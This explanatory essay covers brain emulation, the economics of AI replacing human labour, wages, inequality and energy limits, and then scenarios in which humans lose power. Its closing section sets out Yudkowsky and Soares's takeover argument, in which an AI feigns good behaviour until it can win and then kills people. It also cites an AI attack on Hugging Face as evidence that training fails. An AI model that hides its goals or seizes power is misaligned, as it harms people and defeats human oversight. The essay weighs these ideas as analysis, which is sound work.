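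Learning how a brain's parts behave may be even harder than mapping its wiring. Electron microscope images show that a synapse exists but little of its chemistry, so researchers also have to observe living brains. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons simultaneously, with each neuron distinguishable and fast enough to catch each signal. Zanichelli and colleagues expect such recordings of whole mammalian brains to stay out of reach for the foreseeable future. They propose learning how structure determines function in worms, fish and flies, then applying what they learn to mammals. They estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation.

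In March 2026 a start-up called Eon Systems appeared to make a big advance when it posted a video of a virtual fly walking under the control of an emulated brain. Its chief executive seemed to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the brain model had over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses and controlled a body in a physics simulator.

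Eon Systems' own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), was more modest. It called the fly "very much a work-in-progress" and credited the connectome and brain models that other scientists had built. Neuroscientists quickly found problems. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that the model seemed to have no equivalent of a spinal cord, so it was unclear how the brain moved the legs. Carboncopies, a group that promotes brain emulation, wanted agreed definitions and tests before anyone made such claims.

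*The digital sphinx*, published in eLife, shows why lifelike movement isn't enough to prove that a model emulates a brain. With enough trial-and-error training, its researchers got a simulated worm's brain to control a simulated fly's body, even though no such animal could exist. One of the journal's reviewers read the paper as a rebuttal of Eon. Unlike the sphinx, Eon started from real fly wiring, but a convincing test would compare its model with a real fly in situations the model hadn't been fitted to. Eon ran a real experiment with an existing model of a fly's brain, but nobody has shown that the model emulates the fly whose brain was imaged.

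### How Hanson gets from cheap copies to a new economy

Hanson sets all this aside and assumes that people will be able to make ems cheaply, perhaps within a century. Faced with a problem, an em thinks and feels as the scanned person would. Because brains are so complicated, he expects nobody to redesign them beyond a few useful tweaks.

He then works out what happens to wages. Say accountants earn $40 an hour and an em costs 50 cents an hour to run. Anyone with spare hardware can copy a willing accountant and offer her services for $39. Somebody else will offer the same accountant for $30, and the price keeps falling until her pay is close to what it costs to run her. Hanson expects nearly all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of that cost, or $2 or less in this example. No human could live on that, so humans would stop earning wages.

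This is the strongest part of the argument, because economists ordinarily expect it when anyone can enter a market and supply more of something at a constant cost. It depends on there being enough competition and on governments allowing copying. Hanson thinks about 1,000 scanned people and 1,000 useful tweaks would provide enough competition, but that is a guess. He accepts that a worldwide limit on copies could keep wages up, but says it would require a lot of surveillance.

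Employers would have little reason to copy a tax lawyer if a slightly better one cost the same to run. Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan, and expects the 1,000 most productive clans to earn most of the wages. With 3.4 billion ems, each of those clans would have up to 3.4 million members. A few stars do tend to dominate markets where every buyer can have the best performer, such as recorded music, so it's reasonable to expect a small number of clans to dominate, though the figure of 1,000 is again a guess.

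Copies that Hanson calls spurs would do much of the work. Each would start at the beginning of a working day and end or retire when the day is over. Spurs would cut costs by a factor of two or three, presumably because nobody has to pay for the hours a worker spends asleep or at leisure. Hanson thinks ems would regard the end of a spur as forgetting an afternoon rather than as dying, but this is a claim about psychology that economics can't support.

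Hanson expects ems to crowd into a few huge cities because they run so fast. He expects the cost of running an em to rise in proportion to its speed, and the typical em to run about a thousand times as fast as a human. Ems at that speed can meet comfortably in virtual reality only if they are within about 15 kilometres of each other. Light takes a ten-thousandth of a second to travel 15 kilometres and back, which such an em would experience as a tenth of a second, about as long as a human takes to react. If the other em were 1,500 kilometres away, every reply would seem to take ten seconds. In his scenario, cooling pipes fill about half of each city's volume, perhaps carrying ice slurry in and nearly boiling water out.

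Hanson expects this economy to double in size about once a month. Today a factory can turn out machines quickly, but a new worker takes twenty years to raise. Once factories can make workers too, growth is limited by how long the whole industrial system takes to build a copy of itself. Some 3D printers can already make half their own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could reproduce in about five weeks. Hanson's second argument is that farming societies grew much faster than foragers, and industrial societies grew faster than farmers by a similar factor. Another jump of that size would bring the doubling time to somewhere between a week and a month.

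Faster growth is a fairly standard result when machines can replace workers, but a doubling time of one month is not. Printers need plastic, metal, electricity and space, which could slow growth, and two past jumps in the growth rate are too few to predict the size of a third. Doubling every month would make the economy 4,096 times as large in a year. If electricity use kept pace, it would exceed all the sunlight that reaches the Earth in the sixteenth month. Hanson expects much more efficient computers and thinks the whole era may last only a year or two, which answers this objection but leaves little room for error.

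Humans live outside the cities and support themselves with their investments. If returns matched the em economy's growth, $10,000 would become about $41 million after a year, but people with no investments would gain nothing from this. Hanson expects the human share of all wealth to shrink even as the total rises fast, and he advises people to own assets that don't depend on their wages. He also thinks ems might leave human property alone because they would rely on the same courts and banks, much as people today don't rob pensioners. This is a guess about politics, and humans' wealth would depend on its being right.

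### Caplan's objections

The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, accepted the technology for the sake of argument but disagreed with Hanson's conclusions. In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he asks why employers wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" people they could find, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. If they did, most of what Hanson writes about how ems live would be wrong, because those ems would have hardly any love affairs, office politics or religion.

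Hanson replied that the most productive people he knows are nothing like that, and that he had found no research showing that robot-like workers do best in modern jobs. The two tried to settle the disagreement by checking a sample of Hanson's claims. Caplan, who had said that at least 90% of the details would be wrong, picked five pages at random, marked claims from them in *Hanson's Predictions*, and lowered his estimate to 80%. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson excluded four of the 23 claims as misreadings or quibbles and counted 12 of the remaining 19 (63%) as wrong by Caplan's marks. Half of those 12 marks depended on the premise that ems would be robot-like. Without it, Caplan would have marked only 31% wrong.

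This is a weak test, since one side did the marking and the other re-marked it, but it does show that a large part of the book depends on who gets copied. Hanson's evidence comes from people who chose their careers and could leave them, and it isn't clear that an employer managing a million copies would want the same personality. But Caplan had no evidence of his own that docile people are better at difficult work.

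Caplan also asked why the owners of ems wouldn't motivate them with pain. Hanson answered that threats of pain seem to work only for routine physical labour, and that low wages leave little profit in owning slaves. In *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin*, Caplan pointed out that research on motivation studies workers who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists weren't free to quit and had reason to fear execution, and they built a bomb quickly. This is only one example, and the scientists had other motives, such as fear of America. Still, Caplan is right that studies of free workers can't show that coercion would fail on workers who can't leave. Whether coercion would wrong the ems is a separate question that depends on their moral standing.

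Caplan called monthly doubling of the economy Hanson's "single craziest claim" and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate. He argued that land-use rules alone could stop it, and that the faster people try to grow an economy, the more obstacles they hit at once. Hanson replied that the same argument could have ruled out farming or industry. Obstacles might delay the start, he said, but his book is about what happens after people overcome them, and the first city to do so might dominate the world.

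Caplan has the stronger case on the monthly figure, for which Hanson offers little evidence. But in his final assessment on Econlib, Caplan claimed that the economy will never double even once a year, whatever happens with AI. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked in the comments which physical bottleneck no amount of technology could double in a year. The political and social bottlenecks that Caplan mentions are real, but they are unlikely to all hold everywhere forever.

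His last objection concerns the pensioners. Ems live through millennia in one human year. If each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, Caplan reckoned, the chance over a human year would be about 40%. That takes about a hundred generations. At Hanson's typical speed a year holds a thousand em years, or forty generations of 25 years, and the chance comes to 18%:

$$1 - 0.995^{40} \approx 0.18$$

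Over two years it would be 33%. The correction slightly strengthens Hanson's case, but no human would want to bet their life savings on it. Hanson replied that he had offered a reasonable hope, not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what happens after the first year or two.

Caplan admits that his objections point in opposite directions. If ems are docile, humans stay in charge and grow rich, and he thinks Hanson was silly to call such people "marginalized". If ems are like us, the danger is serious. He also complained that only about 2% of the book is about biological humans. Hanson said very little would happen to them during the em era, even though they would have just lost every job and become extremely wealthy. A reviewer at Bayesian Investor (2016) had nearly the opposite complaint, that the book was too conservative to consider minds stranger than ems.

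### Will ems come first?

Those stranger kinds of AI may well arrive before ems. Hanson assumed that when ems arrived, other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human abilities. His scenario depends on this because an em can earn a living only while nothing cheaper can do its job. He based the assumption on the pace of AI progress up to the time he wrote.

Hanson's forecast has aged badly. By late 2026 Claude was leading a quarter of Anthropic's research, while brain emulation had produced only a disputed emulation of a fly. "Halfway" has no agreed meaning, and AI may still stall for decades on whatever it lacks. But for brain emulations to come first, as Hanson expected, AI would now have to stall long enough for neuroscientists to go from mapping a cubic millimetre of mouse brain to producing a working emulation of a human one.

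The two technologies may also speed each other up. AI already does much of the tracing of neurons, and an AGI could presumably do much more for neuroscience. Human ems might then follow AGI within a few years, but they would have to compete with it, probably at a disadvantage. If an AI system can do a job with 10¹⁵ operations a second and an em needs 10¹⁸, the em costs about a thousand times as much to run. People might still pay for an em of a dead relative, but they wouldn't hire an em for work like accounting that AI could do for less.

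Ems might still be the first software minds to do most human jobs, as in Hanson's scenario, if governments banned the training of advanced AI but allowed brain research to continue, and the ban held for several decades. A limit on computing power, by contrast, would probably hold back ems as well.

### If the copies are AI systems

Much of Hanson's economics applies even if the minds aren't human. Developers train an AI model once, at great expense, and then run as many copies as they have chips for. Customers already start a fresh copy for a task and end it when the task is done, so these copies are much like spurs. A few model families do most of the work, so they resemble clans, though there are perhaps ten of them instead of a thousand.

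That smaller number matters for prices. In Hanson's scenario, wages fall to the cost of hardware because a thousand clans undercut one another. If only three companies had a model that could do an accountant's job, they might keep the price at $10 an hour for work that costs them 50 cents. Human accountants would still have to accept $10 or find other work. The companies would keep the difference, whereas Hanson's ems are often paid workers who can own property.

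Having few clans also makes mistakes harder to contain. A million copies of one accountant would all misread a tax rule the same way. Hanson worried about nepotism within clans, and something like it could arise when copies of a model check each other's work.

Hanson's prediction of giant cities is less likely to hold for AI agents. Fast ems crowd together because they want to talk without awkward pauses. AI agents can tolerate waiting ten subjective seconds for a reply, so their owners can put data centres wherever electricity is cheap. Tasks that need many chips to exchange data constantly would still favour large sites, but not necessarily a few giant cities.

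Almost none of what Hanson says about daily life applies to AI systems, because it comes from human psychology. An AI system has no reason to have the outlook of someone about fifty, to marry or to want a comfortable retirement. Developers can also change an AI system far more than Hanson thought anyone could change an em. They have tried to make their models obedient, as Caplan expected employers to do with ems, but the attack on Hugging Face suggests that they can fail.

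Hanson's hope that human investors would keep their property is weakened most if the software minds are AI systems rather than ems. Ems would remember having been human, and many would have living friends and relatives among those investors. AI systems might use the same banks and courts as humans, which is the other half of his argument, but any attachment they had to humans would have to come from their training.

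## Work, wages and growth when machines do nearly everything

Hanson's ems earn little because anyone can run another copy. The same reasoning applies to any machine that can do a person's whole job, because an employer has no reason to pay the person more than the machine costs. If an hour of the job takes *α* units of computing, and each unit rents for *p*, the hourly wage *w* has a ceiling:

$$w \le \alpha p$$

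Suppose a payroll clerk earns $30 an hour, and a machine needs three chips to do her job at her speed. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, her employer can get the work done for $6 an hour, so she has to accept $6 or find another job. If a better program later needs only one chip, the most she can earn doing that job falls to $2 an hour.

The rent on chips matters as much as their number. If drug companies were bidding $20 an hour for every chip, replacing the clerk would cost $60 an hour and she would keep her $30 wage. A machine that can do a job lowers the wage only once it costs less than the worker. The ceiling on wages also assumes that the machine's suppliers compete with each other and that customers don't mind who does the work.

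### Restrepo's economy

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models a whole economy around this ceiling. He assumes that computers will eventually be able to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing, using robots where necessary, and that the world's computing power will grow without limit. (He discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.)

Restrepo's model distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. If the amount of bottleneck work stays fixed, either output eventually stops growing or the value of an extra hour of that work rises without limit. Likely examples are farming, energy production and science. Supplementary work can stay fixed while the economy grows, and its price won't rise without limit. He suggests hospitality, literature and design as examples, and concedes that academic economics may be one too.

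Suppose people did all the farming and machines did everything else. As the machines multiplied, everything except food would become plentiful, and the price of food would rise until it was profitable to use chips in farm robots, however many chips that took. The same would happen with any other bottleneck, so machines would end up doing at least part of the work in every one. People could still farm, but a farmhand's work would be worth only as much as the computing it saved.

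If all work is bottleneck work, total output *Y* becomes

$$Y = A(Q + H)$$

where *Q* is the machines' computing power, *H* is the computing power it would take to replace every human worker, and *A* is the output from one unit of computing. Before AGI, people and machines need each other, so adding machines makes workers more valuable. Afterwards their contributions simply add up. Output grows as fast as computing power does, wages stay at the cost of the computing they replace, and the labour share (the part of all income paid to human workers) is *H*/(*Q* + *H*), which tends to zero.

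How much computing would that take? *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts the world's AI capacity at about 10²² operations a second. With four billion workers, and Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations a second for each brain, the formula gives:

| Computing power (operations a second) | Workers it could replace | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 10 million | 99.8% |
| 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 billion | 50% |
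| 10²⁶ | 100 billion | 4% |
| 2 × 10²⁷ | 2 trillion | 0.2% |

The first row is only a starting point, since the formula doesn't apply until machines can do all the bottleneck work. If computing power doubled every year, it would grow from the first row's level to the last row's in less than 18 years.

Growth would be faster if machines also did the science. Restrepo finds that output would then grow at (1 + 1/*β*) times the growth rate of computing power, where *β* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If computing power grows by 20% a year and *β* is 2, output grows by 30% a year. That growth would be extraordinarily fast but steady, and it would become explosive only if growth in computing power did.

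Restrepo also finds, reassuringly, that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AGI and carry on as before, so the market has to pay them at least what they would earn there. However, his pre-AGI economy has no computing power, and his model contains no other kind of capital. Real workers use lorries, tractors and factories, and in a zone without AGI they would have to compete with an economy full of robots to rent them.

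### How far wages could fall

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, do include capital that workers already use. In their model, machines take over tasks in order of how much computing each one needs, and people crowd into the tasks that are left. Meanwhile investors build more machines, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Wages depend on which of these happens faster. People stay scarce, and well paid, as long as

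$$\frac{K}{L} > \frac{\Phi}{1-\Phi}$$

where *K*/*L* is the amount of capital per worker and Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. The simulations start with 4.6 units of capital per worker and 61% of tasks automated. If nobody invested any more, people would stop being scarce once machines could do 82% of tasks, so wages can collapse while there is still work that only people can do.

| Scenario | Automation | Output | Wages |
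|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Grows about 2% a year | Rise roughly with output |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Growth reaches 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Takes off sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then a long tail | Grows as capital accumulates | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

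With these settings, the wage starts at about 1.4 in the model's units and falls by nearly two-thirds, to 0.5. A worker with no machines would also earn 0.5. This explains how Restrepo can find that wages never fall below their level before machines while Korinek and Suh find a collapse, because workers end up no worse off than they would be without machines but much worse off than when production with machines still required their labor.

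The result gets worse if something essential is in fixed supply. When Korinek and Suh assume that minerals earn a tenth of all income, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and labor stops being scarce after 25 years.

Matthew Barnett, one of the founders of Mechanize, thinks wages could fall below what a person needs to survive. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, he put the chance at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. His argument depends on the limited supply of land, energy and anything else that investment can't increase. If the number of workers (human and artificial) and the amount of capital both grow *n*-fold while land stays fixed, wages fall by a factor of *n*<sup>*c*</sup>, where *c* is the share of income that goes to land.

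*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, puts natural resources' share of income today at about 5%. At that share, a thousandfold increase in workers and capital would cut wages by 29%, which modest technological progress could offset. If the share were 30%, wages would fall by 87%, and technology would have to become eight times as productive to make up for it.

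Barnett expects technological progress to keep pace with the growing number of machines for many years, but not forever. Productivity growth of even 1% a year would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress runs out, adding more machines lowers wages.

In the past, hunger put a floor under wages. When pay fell too low, people died, and the survivors earned more because labour was scarcer. Machines that can replace people remove this floor, because deaths no longer make labour scarce. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. Solar panels on the same land might average 80 kilowatts, enough to run 80 software minds at a kilowatt each. If land became so scarce that crops and solar panels competed for it, a person would have to outbid 80 software minds for the land needed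 to grow their food.

### What could keep wages up

Economists often argue that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or cook 10 meals in an hour, while a person can write one report or cook one meal. In the time each takes to cook a meal, the machine could write ten reports and the person only one, so it makes sense for the person to cook, even though the machine is better at both.

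This shows that there can still be work for people, but not that the work pays enough to live on. Since a machine can make ten meals in the hour the cook takes to make one, her hour can't be worth more than a tenth of the machine's. She can earn at most $50 an hour if the machine costs $500 an hour, and at most 5 cents if it costs 50 cents. Comparative advantage therefore protects wages only while machines are expensive. Restrepo adds that once there are enough machines, it is efficient for them to cook as well.

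A better reply is that people may want other people to do some jobs. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with Trammell and Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, discusses a "relational sector" that may stay scarce. Korinek and Suh find that enough "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, could keep wages growing even if machines could do everything.

If output rose a thousandfold and people spent 5% of it on human services, total wages would be about 75 times what they are today. Restrepo doubts that people would still prefer humans if machines were good enough, and asks whether anyone would deny a sick child the best medical care because it lacked a human touch. His argument is persuasive for medicine but much less so for weddings or football. If customers want a person because she is a person, computing can't replace her, and his first assumption is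 false.

The preference for human service, however, does little for wages if most income goes to owners who reinvest it in more chips, or to software that doesn't share the preference. The preference would also fade if people came to enjoy the company of software just as much.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, thinks a few slow tasks, which he calls "weak links", could hold back everything else for a long time. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that each of us has 100 million times as many transistors on our desk as people had in the 1970s, yet we are not 100 million times as productive. If tasks complement each other as strongly as Korinek and Suh assume, an unlimited free supply of the tasks that make up a share *s* of the economy multiplies output by only 1/(1 − *s*). If software is 2% of the economy, unlimited free software would make us about 2% richer.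 Unlimited supplies of half of all tasks would double output, and 99% would raise it a hundredfold.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use this idea to simulate the future. If AI continues the broad pattern of past automation, American growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. The paper is preliminary, and it relies on a chatbot to estimate which tasks people automated each year, a step Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) finds Jones's reasons for a slow start convincing.

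Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, because it expects automation to happen earlier than Jones allows. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also traces most of the gap between the two camps to weak links. The disagreement is largely about how wide a range of tasks AI will be able to do. Past machines left weak links because each could do only a few things. AGI can by definition do nearly all cognitive work, so most of the remaining weak links would have to be outside cognitive work.

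The tasks left to people might be physical. Some things that toddlers do easily, such as walking across a cluttered room, are much harder for machines than algebra. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* shows that if physical tasks need enough computing, people can go on doing them for a long time and keep a positive share of income. This protection lasts only until computing becomes plentiful or someone finds a way to control robots with less of it. It also does little for lawyers who don't want to switch to physical work.

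*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the bottleneck will be checking what machines do. Companies that deploy agents faster than people can check the agents' work will produce a lot of output that looks valuable but isn't. This seems right for many jobs in 2026. But people are no longer the bottleneck where software can check the work, as Lean does with mathematical proofs.

Weak links slow growth because other work depends on a scarce task, and that scarcity also raises the wages of whoever does it. If one of these bottlenecks lasts, the boom may be smaller, but people may keep a larger share of it.

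### Who owns the machines

Falling wages need not make people poor. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to be much better off after full automation, because people earn money from investments as well as wages. But Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and that 42% owned no shares in 2022.

In the past, when the rich accumulated capital, some of the benefit went to workers. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so extra hammers earned their owners less and made labour more valuable. Trammell and Patel think full automation will end this. Robots don't need workers to operate them, so they would stay useful as they multiply, and the share of income that goes to capital would rise towards 100%.

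The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth, and above 0.9 for shares in public companies. If nearly all income came from capital, income would become at least as unequal as wealth. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Income could become even more unequal than wealth because poorer families hold much of their wealth in their homes, and an ordinary house in Kansas City, for example, would contribute nothing to an economy of chips and robots.

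The gap could then keep growing. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes that earn 20% a year, and one reinvests 90% of its income while the other reinvests half. After fifty years the first is 33 times as rich as the second. Today the second family's children could catch up by getting good jobs, but not in an automated economy. Poor countries would have the same problem, because much of their growth has come from giving underused workers better equipment.

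Trammell and Patel propose a steep, progressive global tax on capital. It has to be global because robot factories can be built anywhere. If one country raises its tax when capital earns 5% a year, investors need about a decade of reinvesting their returns elsewhere before the low-tax country has twice as much capital. If capital earns 100% a year, they need one year. The tax would also work only if voters without economic power could still get governments to impose it.

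Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, agrees that capital's share may rise a lot but doubts that it will reach 100%. That would require machines to be perfect substitutes for people in everything, or capital to keep growing forever. Capital keeps growing only while it earns enough to cover its loss of value, plus the 3–5% a year that savers want in return for delaying spending. Fast progress makes machines obsolete sooner, so they lose value faster. In Korinek and Suh's model, growth after full automation would stop if capital lost 46% of its value each year instead of 10%.

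Obsolescence slows growth less than that number suggests, though. Unlike a broken chip, which leaves the world with less computing power, an obsolete chip still works and has lost value only because better ones are now cheap.

Albrecht's argument is stronger when applied to the transition. If capital's share rose from 40% to 70% and stayed there for decades, people would still depend on wages, and a heavy tax on capital would leave them with fewer machines and lower pay. Introducing Trammell and Patel's tax too early could therefore hurt the people it was meant to help, but if a government waited too long, the capital might already have left.

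Zvi complains in *Dos Capital* that arguments about the economics of AI often leave their key assumptions unstated. An important assumption here, as in Hanson's scenario, is that humans will still own anything.

Suppose ownership only partly survives. If output grows a thousandfold and the human share of all income, from wages and investments together, falls to 1%, total human income would be ten times what it is today (1,000 × 0.01). Whether that is good for most people depends on how the income is divided. If a tenth of the population received 99% of it, everyone else would live on about 11% of today's average.

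The tenfold gain would also apply only to some goods. People could buy far more of anything machines make. But if land kept its share of income, rents would rise a thousandfold, and someone whose income had risen tenfold could afford only a hundredth as much land as before. Somebody or something other than humans would decide how to spend the remaining 99% of income.

### Power, land and heat

Most of this economy would be physical. It would need data centres to run the software, robots to do physical work, and power stations, mines and factories to supply both. This machinery is still small compared with the human economy. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, and expected that to more than double by 2030. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million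 industrial robots at work in 2024. A billion robots drawing 500 watts each would need about 15% of the electricity the world now generates.

Humanity uses energy of all kinds at a rate of roughly 20 terawatts. Nearly all of it ends up as heat, and for now this hardly affects the climate, which is warming because of greenhouse gases. With 100 times as much energy use, that would no longer be true. Spread over the Earth's surface of 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, the heat would come to

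$$\frac{100 \times 20 \times 10^{12}\ \text{W}}{5.1 \times 10^{14}\ \text{m}^2} \approx 3.9\ \text{W/m}^2$$

The heat released by a hundredfold rise in energy use would have about the same effect as doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, which climate scientists' best estimate is would eventually warm the planet by about 3°C. Fusion would not avoid this, because using energy releases heat whatever its source. If energy use grew by 2% a year, it would take about 230 years to rise a hundredfold. At the 18% output growth in Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, it would take 28 years, unless output came to need less energy.

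Sunlight that already reaches the Earth is the main exception. Most of it turns into heat anyway, so using it to run computers first would add little heat, although dark panels on pale desert would absorb some light that the sand used to reflect. But panels averaging 40 watts per square metre would have to cover 50 million square kilometres, about a third of the Earth's land, to supply 2,000 terawatts. Builders could put panels at sea, or move the computers into space and release the heat there.

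If each software mind used a kilowatt, 2,000 terawatts would run two trillion of them, about 240 for every person alive. By Restrepo's formula, human workers would then earn 0.2% of all income. More efficient chips could lower this share, but Restrepo's assumption that computing power will grow without limit can't hold on one planet. He cites an estimate that computing power could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second, which would take the resources of a great many stars.

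### Jobs and firms in 2026

So far there is no sign of a general collapse in wages or employment. *No Widespread Displacement*, an August 2026 paper by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford, reported that weakness in employment was concentrated among young workers. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This could be an early effect of automation, since beginners often do the simple tasks that machines learn first, but other causes are hard to rule out, such as firms having hired too many people a few years earlier.

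More firms are adopting AI, but slowly by the standards of the AI companies. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but that the share of firms seeing any effect on profits had stayed at 37%.

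The clearest evidence for weak links comes from software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. People still have to decide what to build, check it and persuade others to use it. If AI systems took over those tasks too, the gap could close quickly.

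This evidence counts against predictions of mass unemployment by 2026, but it does little to decide between the models. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, wages rise slightly for years before they collapse, so workers would see rising wages at first under either outcome. It would be more informative to know how many tasks only people can still do, and whether pay for those tasks is still rising.

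## How humans could be displaced, and whether that would be a loss

In Hanson's scenario, humans lose their jobs but keep their property. In other scenarios, they also lose their property, their say in what happens, and their lives. Software minds could take power by force or trickery (seizure), people could gradually lose all their influence (gradual loss), or people could deliberately give power away (handover). Evidence against one of these often isn't evidence against the others. For example, an AI that always obeyed its owner would never seize power, but its obedience might speed up gradual loss, because owners would trust it with more.

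### Seizure

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A company builds an AI that is far better than people at planning, science and persuasion.
2. Training leaves the AI with goals that nobody chose.
3. Humans are in the way of those goals, because they use resources and might switch the AI off or build a rival to it.
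4. The AI behaves well until it is strong enough to win.
5. It wins, and humans die, either because it kills them or because its factories make the Earth uninhabitable.

They support the second step with a comparison to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but it produced people who use contraception and put calorie-free sweetener in their coffee. Similarly, training an AI to be helpful might produce one that wants something that went along with helpfulness during training but no longer does later.

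Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the training method behind today's chatbots, thinks training an AI is more like breeding animals than like evolution. As he wrote in *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022), developers can deliberately shape an AI, whereas evolution had no plan. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and obedience would quite plausibly be friendly and obedient. Even so, in 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%.

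Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that breeders judge animals by their behaviour, and that an AI, unlike a dog, might behave well because it has worked out that it is being selected for its behaviour. They also stress that tests on an AI too weak to win can't show what it would do once it could win.

Breeding seems closer to what developers do, but we can't learn from either comparison how reliably training works. The attack on Hugging Face shows that it sometimes fails badly. The fourth step is the weakest because it requires an AI to go from controllable to unstoppable without first making a clumsy attempt that leads people to stop it, and people noticed that attack in July 2026. If capabilities grow gradually, there should be more such warnings. But developers also have to act on them, and so far they have only paused. I think Yudkowsky and Soares give good reasons to take seizure seriously,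 but much weaker reasons to be nearly certain of it.

The biophysicist Gregory Stock doubts that an AI would want to get rid of humans, and argues in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'* that they are too useful. Their usefulness would protect them only while a person could do some job more cheaply than a robot.

Christiano has suggested, as another reason for hope, that an AI that cared about humans even slightly might spare them, since doing so would take so little of its resources. The Earth catches less than a two-billionth of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky replied in *The Sun Is Big, But Superintelligences Will Not Spare Earth a Little Sunlight* (2024) that the same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune is about $77, and Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford it. Yudkowsky is right that being able to give something up easily isn't a reason to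 give it. But people do give small sums to causes they care about a little, so Christiano's argument depends on whether the AI would care about humans at all.

### Gradual loss of influence

Humans might lose control permanently even if no AI rebels. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why states, markets and culture mostly serve people fairly well. One is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, boycotting and arguing. The other is that these institutions need people to work, fight, pay taxes and pass on ideas. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate the second reason because nobody has seen a society that didn't need people. If machines do all these things better, institutions can prosper even if people don't.

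Humans could be displaced first in markets. Consumer spending is about 70% of the American economy, and most consumers get their money by working. Companies make coffee because people who want coffee can pay for it. In *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball of OpenAI imagines a company whose AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts and allocate its capital, so that human managers only slow it down. Its owners have a strong incentive to let the AI systems run it. If most companies do the same, machines may become the main customers as well as the main workers.

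Culture has a similar safeguard. An ideology that ruins everyone who believes it tends to run out of believers, which limits the harm it can do. That limit disappears if AI systems can keep ideas going without people. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of Sydney, a moody, hostile character that Microsoft's chatbot sometimes slipped into in early 2023. People wrote about Sydney online, the text found its way into training data, and other companies' models can now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting.

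States are the clearest case. Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from workers and the rest from companies. After AGI it raises $500 billion, but workers contribute only $15 billion. At first, citizens may just notice better hospitals. But several of the government's reasons for treating them well have gone:

- Schools used to pay for themselves. If educating a child costs $150,000 and brings in $250,000 of extra tax over a career, the treasury gains $100,000. Once graduates earn almost nothing, schooling is a gift.
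- A month-long general strike used to cost the treasury nearly 7% of its yearly revenue. Now it costs 0.25%.
- A president who ordered soldiers to fire on a crowd had to worry that they would refuse. Armed drones do as their software tells them.
- Elections continue, but a government that ignored the result would no longer need thousands of officials to go along with it.

A country could displace its people without anyone meaning them harm. Each year its finance minister can choose between spending on pensions and spending on data centres, and rival countries that choose data centres grow faster.

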